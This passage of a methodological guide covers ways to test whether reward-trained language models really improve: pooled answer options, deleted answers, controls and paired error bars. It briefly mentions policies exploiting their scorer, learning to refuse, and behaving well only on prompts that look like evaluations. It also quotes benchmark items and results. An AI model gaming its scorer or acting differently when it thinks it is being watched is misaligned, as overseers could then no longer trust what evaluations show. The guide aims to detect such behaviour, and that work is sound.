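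### One pool of answers for several questions

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues developed the second and third formats in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026). In both, the model gets several questions about the same passage, image, video or topic, with all their options in one list. It must match each question with its answer and may use each option only once. Nobody has to write new questions or distractors.

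Suppose one question asks which planet has the shortest day and offers Earth, Jupiter, Mercury and Saturn. Another asks which planet is closest to the Sun and offers Mars, Mercury, Neptune and Venus. Mercury appears twice, so the pool has seven planets. With $N$ questions and $M$ options, a random assignment gets everything right with probability

$$\frac{(M-N)!}{M!}$$

which is 1 in 42 here, compared with 1 in 16 for two separate questions. For five four-option questions with no repeated options, the chance falls from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 1.9 million.

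A model that recognises the right answer should find it in either list, as long as no other option in the pool also answers the question. Eltahir and colleagues therefore call the accuracy lost to pooling the "elimination credit", because a model could earn it in ordinary multiple choice by ruling out a question's own distractors. They tested 18 models on eight benchmarks, and every model lost accuracy on every benchmark it took. The table shows some of the results, in per cent, on QuALITY, a set of questions about long articles. The last two columns show how often a model gave an answer in the test where the right one was deleted.

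| Model | Multiple choice | Pooled | Answered anyway, pool | Answered anyway, with a "none" option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5 | 92.3 | 16.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.6 | 87.3 | 27.8 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.7 | 78.7 | 69.8 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7 | 69.0 | 99.3 | 52.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6 | 56.2 | 87.7 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1 | 58.3 | 97.0 | 56.3 |
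| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 | 46.7 | 94.5 | 38.0 |

The strongest model lost about 3 points and the weakest about 24. gpt-oss-120b beat Gemma 3 12B with ordinary options but fell behind it with the pool. Larger groups make the task harder without requiring new labels. When the group grew from three questions to six, the share of groups that Qwen3-32B got entirely right fell from 35% to 9%, while its accuracy per question fell only from 70% to 64%.

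A pooled prompt is longer, which might lower accuracy by itself. To check, the team replaced every distractor with a correct answer from another group and kept the pool the same size. Five models averaged 84.2% on this version, compared with 75.8% with ordinary options and 59.6% with the normal pool. So the normal pool is hard because its distractors are plausible. The test doesn't rule out a small effect from prompt length, though, because unrelated options are so easy to dismiss that they could hide it.

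The name "elimination credit" is also slightly too strong. On QuALITY, models chose from the question's own four options 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. They could evidently still tell which options belonged to which question, so pooling weakens elimination without removing it. When Gemini 3.6 Flash stayed within a question's own options, it was right 90.2% of the time, close to its 91.6% on ordinary multiple choice. Its lower score with pooled options came from choosing other questions' answers, which could reflect partial knowledge of the article as easily as reliance on a trick.

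Some pooled questions have two right answers. Three models screened for them, and at least two of the three flagged the same question in 7.5% of cases. Leaving out the affected groups raised the share of groups that Gemini 3.6 Flash got entirely right from 52.0% to 56.2%. Researchers should remove such questions before training.

Eltahir and colleagues tested finished models and had them answer without step-by-step reasoning wherever possible. To test a reward, a developer would run both formats before and after training, and allow step-by-step reasoning if the policy learned to use it. The change in elimination credit is the multiple-choice gain minus the pooled gain. If training adds 12 points with ordinary options and 4 with the pool, 8 of the 12 points depended on the short lists.

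### Deleting the right answer or the evidence

If the researcher deletes Jupiter from the planet pool, the correct response to the first question is "none". The researcher knows which answers are missing and can therefore still grade responses exactly. Eltahir and colleagues deleted two of the five answers in each QuALITY group and told the models that they could write "none", but not how often that would be correct. Seven of the eight open-weight models gave an answer other than "none" to at least 87% of the questions whose answers had been deleted.

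Accuracy on answerable questions is a poor guide to how often a model answers unanswerable ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 75.0% and 75.3% on the questions whose answers remained, but Flash-Lite answered the questions whose answers had been removed more than twice as often as 3.6 Flash did. The rate also varies by subject, and even Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 38% of the unanswerable questions on GPQA.

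Printing "none of these" as an option lowered the rate at which every model answered unanswerable questions, but ten of the eleven also rejected more right answers. A developer has to report both errors, because a policy that always picks "none" would never answer an unanswerable question. If the untrained model already answers nearly all the unanswerable questions, training can't raise the rate much, so a change is easier to detect in the version with a printed "none".

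The team also deleted the passage, images or video and kept the options. On QuALITY, the models lost 56% of their accuracy with ordinary options and 49% with the pool. On RACE, a set of school reading tests, they lost 43% and 37%. Pooling therefore does not make a model rely more on the evidence, and a transfer test needs a separate check for that. QuALITY would have looked worse if the team had not first removed the 49.7% of questions that at least two of three models answered correctly without the article. If the models had guessed at random, this filter would have removed 15.6%.

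### Benchmarks for longer tasks

For long explanations, *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides 144 research requests with 44,102 criteria, about 306 per request. Each criterion tests whether a report covers one relationship between two topics, taken from Wikipedia, and the agent sees only the request. The score is the geometric mean of breadth (how many directions the report covers) and depth (how far it follows chains of related facts). The best of 16 agents, Claude Opus 5, scored 57.04%. The judge's verdicts matched human labels with a macro-F1 of 0.893.

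These criteria measure coverage, so a policy might raise its score by writing more, and a good report that takes another direction loses points. A developer should therefore also check a sample of claims for truth. The tools also have to stay the same before and after training. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.53% with its provider's web search and 47.94% in a framework that searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, perhaps partly because the criteria also come from Wikipedia.

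*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a text, a question and a schema that its JSON record must follow. A record that breaks the schema scores zero. Otherwise, the main score is the share of fields whose values exactly match the answer key. The best model reached 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text extracted from document images and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, followed the schema 99.3% of the time but got the whole record right only 46.9% of the time.

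Exact matching marks "United States" wrong if the key has "American", so a policy could score higher by learning the key's style. The keys may also be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* estimates that about 3% of its text records still had errors after checking. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports major errors in every structured-output dataset it examined and offers four sets with verified keys. *LLMStructBench* (2026) separates form from content in the same way for data in everyday emails.

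For tool use, *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used eight benchmarks to test an agent that searches the web, reads pages and writes answers or reports. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find, Mind2Web 2 has 120 tasks that require cited evidence, and DeepResearch Bench has 100 report requests. The team first trained the agent to imitate successful searches, then trained it with rubric rewards. The rubric rewards substantially improved its reports but slightly lowered its scores on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, which need more expert reasoning.

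The same study has an example of a habit tied to the training tools. After imitation training, the agent did worse on BrowseComp-Plus, which allows only one search tool, because it kept calling others. A developer who tests only with the training tools would miss this.

*EvoCowork* (2026) covers office work. Fixed rules make up 70% of its score and a visual judgement makes up 30%, and its developers compared the scores with human ratings. For conversations, SYCON Bench and *FIGS* already include several turns of pressure from a user.

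### Tasks without an agreed answer

Experts often disagree about which long response is better. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), only 46.7% of pairs of expert scores for business cases were within ten percentage points of each other, though this comes from ten grading assignments. A test can't show that a grader is more accurate than the people used to check it. A five-point gain on such tasks might mean only that the policy's responses are now closer to what one group prefers.

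Asking judges about things they can observe helps them agree. *LH-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long design and enterprise tasks, replaced eight rubrics written by a language model with four written by experts. Under one of the new rubrics, for example, judges check whether the agent created a certain file before the components. Agreement between judges rose by 0.15 on the kappa scale. But two people can agree that a file exists and still disagree about whether the design is good. For research plans, moral advice and creative writing, a developer should publish the level of human agreement next to the score and call the result a preference rather than an accuracy.

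### Controls

The untrained model needs the same prompts and tools as the policy, and the same program has to read both models' answers. When Lyu applied several published answer-reading programs to identical outputs, the largest and smallest gains for the same pair of models differed by a median of 15 points. An answer that the program can't read should count as wrong for both models, since skipping such answers may leave out the hard questions. Keeping every output lets anyone regrade the answers later.

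A second policy should train with an uninformative reward, such as the real scorer's rewards shuffled among the answers in each group. This policy gets the same questions and the same spread of rewards, but the rewards no longer depend on the answers. Uninformative rewards can still raise scores. Gupta and Joshi report that a Qwen model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 under random rewards, compared with 29.1 under correct ones. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found steady gains only with correct rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have seen. The test questions should therefore be new if possible.

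One run of this control isn't enough. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, 16 random-reward runs started from the same checkpoint with 13.5% accuracy and used the same fixed set of responses. The best run finished at 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) confirms that the effect also depends on the starting model, since Qwen3-8B gained from incorrect rewards while a Llama and an OLMo model barely did. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a continuing disagreement among researchers about when random rewards help. A developer can still use the control by starting it from the same checkpoint as the main policy, running it several times, and crediting the scorer only with the gain beyond the control's average.

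A third policy should train on the answer key, with the same questions and number of updates. Its gain is a rough ceiling on how much an accurate reward can improve a policy in this training setup, since the key may reject valid wordings. If even this policy barely improves on free responses, as in the audio experiment, the test can't distinguish a good scorer from a bad one, and the developer needs different questions, a stronger model or longer training.

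The last control removes the evidence, as the audio study did by replacing recordings with silence. For a text question with no passage, the researcher can delete the question and leave only the options. Any gain that remains didn't come from better use of the removed material.

### What to decide before training

A developer who looks at seven formats and then chooses the most flattering one will usually find something to report. If training had no effect and the seven results were independent, there would still be about a 30% chance that at least one showed a difference at the usual 5% level. The developer should therefore write down the questions, prompts, graders and number of training runs in advance, and name the one format that decides the result. Pass marks might look like this:

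- The whole 95% interval for the gain on short free responses is above 1 point.
- The audit grader's rate of accepting wrong answers rises by no more than 2 points.
- Accuracy falls by no more than 10 points in any category with at least 100 questions.

These numbers are only examples. A medical developer might set a much lower limit on the loss in one category than a trivia game developer would.

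At least one format must play no part in any decision about the model. If developers choose a checkpoint, a learning rate or a scorer by its results on free responses, free response becomes a selection format, even if the policy never trained on it. They could then keep tables for the final test. If the policy fails on tables and they retrain it to fix the problem, tables also become a selection format, and the next version needs a new format for its final test.

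The grading criteria can leak in the same way. Xie, Lin and colleagues rewarded reports on four criteria from DeepResearch Bench: instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. Their score on that benchmark is still useful, but it doesn't show how the policy performs on criteria it wasn't trained on.

### The error of a gain

Suppose 1,000 questions go to the model before and after training. Training corrects 80 answers and makes 50 others wrong. The gain is $(80 - 50)/1000$, or 3.0 points. The other 870 questions tell the researcher nothing about the direction of the change, so most of the uncertainty comes from the 130 that changed. With $b$ corrected answers, $c$ newly wrong ones and $n$ questions, the standard error is

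$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{130 - 0.9}}{1000} \approx 0.0114$$

or about 1.1 points. The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is about 0.8 to 5.2 points. The gain is probably real, but it could be trivial.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions. Treating the two scores as unrelated discards information. For a rise in accuracy from 40% to 43%, the unpaired standard error would be 2.2 points and the interval would run from about −1.3 to 7.3 points. Even with pairing, if 13% of answers change, detecting a true gain of 2 points four times out of five takes about 2,500 questions.

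Questions about the same passage aren't independent, because a model that misreads the passage may get several wrong. The researcher then has to calculate the standard error from whole groups of questions. On one reading benchmark, Miller found that grouping tripled the standard error. In the example above, even a 50% increase would widen the interval to about −0.3 to 6.3. Answer pools have the same problem, because one misplaced option can affect two questions.

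Asking each question several times reduces the error caused by variation in the model's answers. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, averaging four answers per question instead of using one halves the variance. Repeated answers don't measure differences between training runs, so the developer also has to train several times and report the spread.

Comparing many rewards also requires a stricter cut-off for significance. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a related paired test on 500 questions to compare five policies, each trained with a different reward, against the starting model. Two differences were far too large to be chance, and two were not significant. The fifth had a p-value of 0.017, which passes the usual cut-off of 0.05 but not the cut-off of 0.01 given by a standard correction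 for five comparisons.

### When the transfer ratio breaks down

The transfer ratio is only as reliable as its denominator, the gain in the training format. Suppose the 3.0-point gain came from the training format and the policy gained 1.5 points on free responses, for a ratio of 0.5. The training gain could be anywhere from 0.8 to 5.2 points, so even if the 1.5 were exact, the ratio could be from about 0.3 to 1.9. That range includes both poor transfer and a larger gain without the options than with them. If the training gain were 15 points with the same error, the ratio would be between 0.09 and 0.12.

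If the interval for the training gain includes zero, the ratio can be very large or change sign. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour that spreads after narrow training, therefore checks the interval for the denominator first and calculates the ratio only if that interval excludes zero. Lyu is stricter and requires the whole interval to be above 2 points. The 3.0-point gain would fail that test. To combine several benchmarks, Lyu adds up the gains before dividing, so that one tiny gain can't dominate the average.

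The difference between the two gains is a safer main result because it stays meaningful even if training produced no gain. For each question, the researcher subtracts the change without options from the change with them, then averages over all the questions and calculates the paired error as before.

### Reading the pattern of results

| Result | Most likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
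| Gains with options and in free responses, confirmed by the audit grader | The policy learned something that doesn't depend on the options | Whether shuffled rewards produce the same gains |
| A gain with options only | The policy learned to use the options, or learned just enough to choose among them | The pooled and deleted-answer tests, and training on the key without options |
| A gain under the training scorer but not the audit grader | The policy exploits the scorer, or the audit grader rejects its new wording | Have people read the answers on which the two graders disagree |
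| A scorer that ranks free responses correctly, but a poor policy | The scorer fails on answers that appear during training, its scores are too close together, or the recipe can't teach the task | Grade the trained policy's own answers, and compare with training on the key |
| A good average with one category lost | The scorer rejects right answers of that kind, and the policy has learned to refuse | Results by category, with refusals blocked |

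The steps between ordinary options and free response help most with the second row, which is the hardest to interpret. Suppose a policy gains 12 points with ordinary options, 11 with the options reordered, 4 with the pool and 3 on short free responses. A preference for certain letters explains little of the 12-point gain. Most of it depended on the short list of options, and nearly all the rest carried over to answers the policy wrote itself. If the gains were 12, 11, 10 and 2 instead, the policy would have become better at recognising right answers among plausible ones but hardly better at producing them. That might be good enough for a system that chooses from a catalogue, but not for one that answers patients' questions.

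Several patterns can occur together. A policy might improve in both formats but get worse in one category, so the developer still needs to check the last row even if the first shows a good result.

### What no format test can show

A policy that passes in seven formats may still fail in an eighth. Passing also doesn't show how the policy reached its answers. And where people disagree about what a good response is, testing in a new format won't provide a standard for judging responses.

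A more serious gap is that a policy could behave as intended when a prompt looks like an evaluation and differently when it seems to come from a real user. All seven formats might share features that reveal a test, such as a tidy question, a complete set of documents and no consequences for anyone, and the policy would then pass all seven. Developers can make the tasks look more like ordinary use, but they can't be sure they have removed every clue because they don't know which ones the policy relies on. Comparing test results with a sample of real conversations may expose a difference, but only after people have started using the model and only for behaviour that someone can grade.
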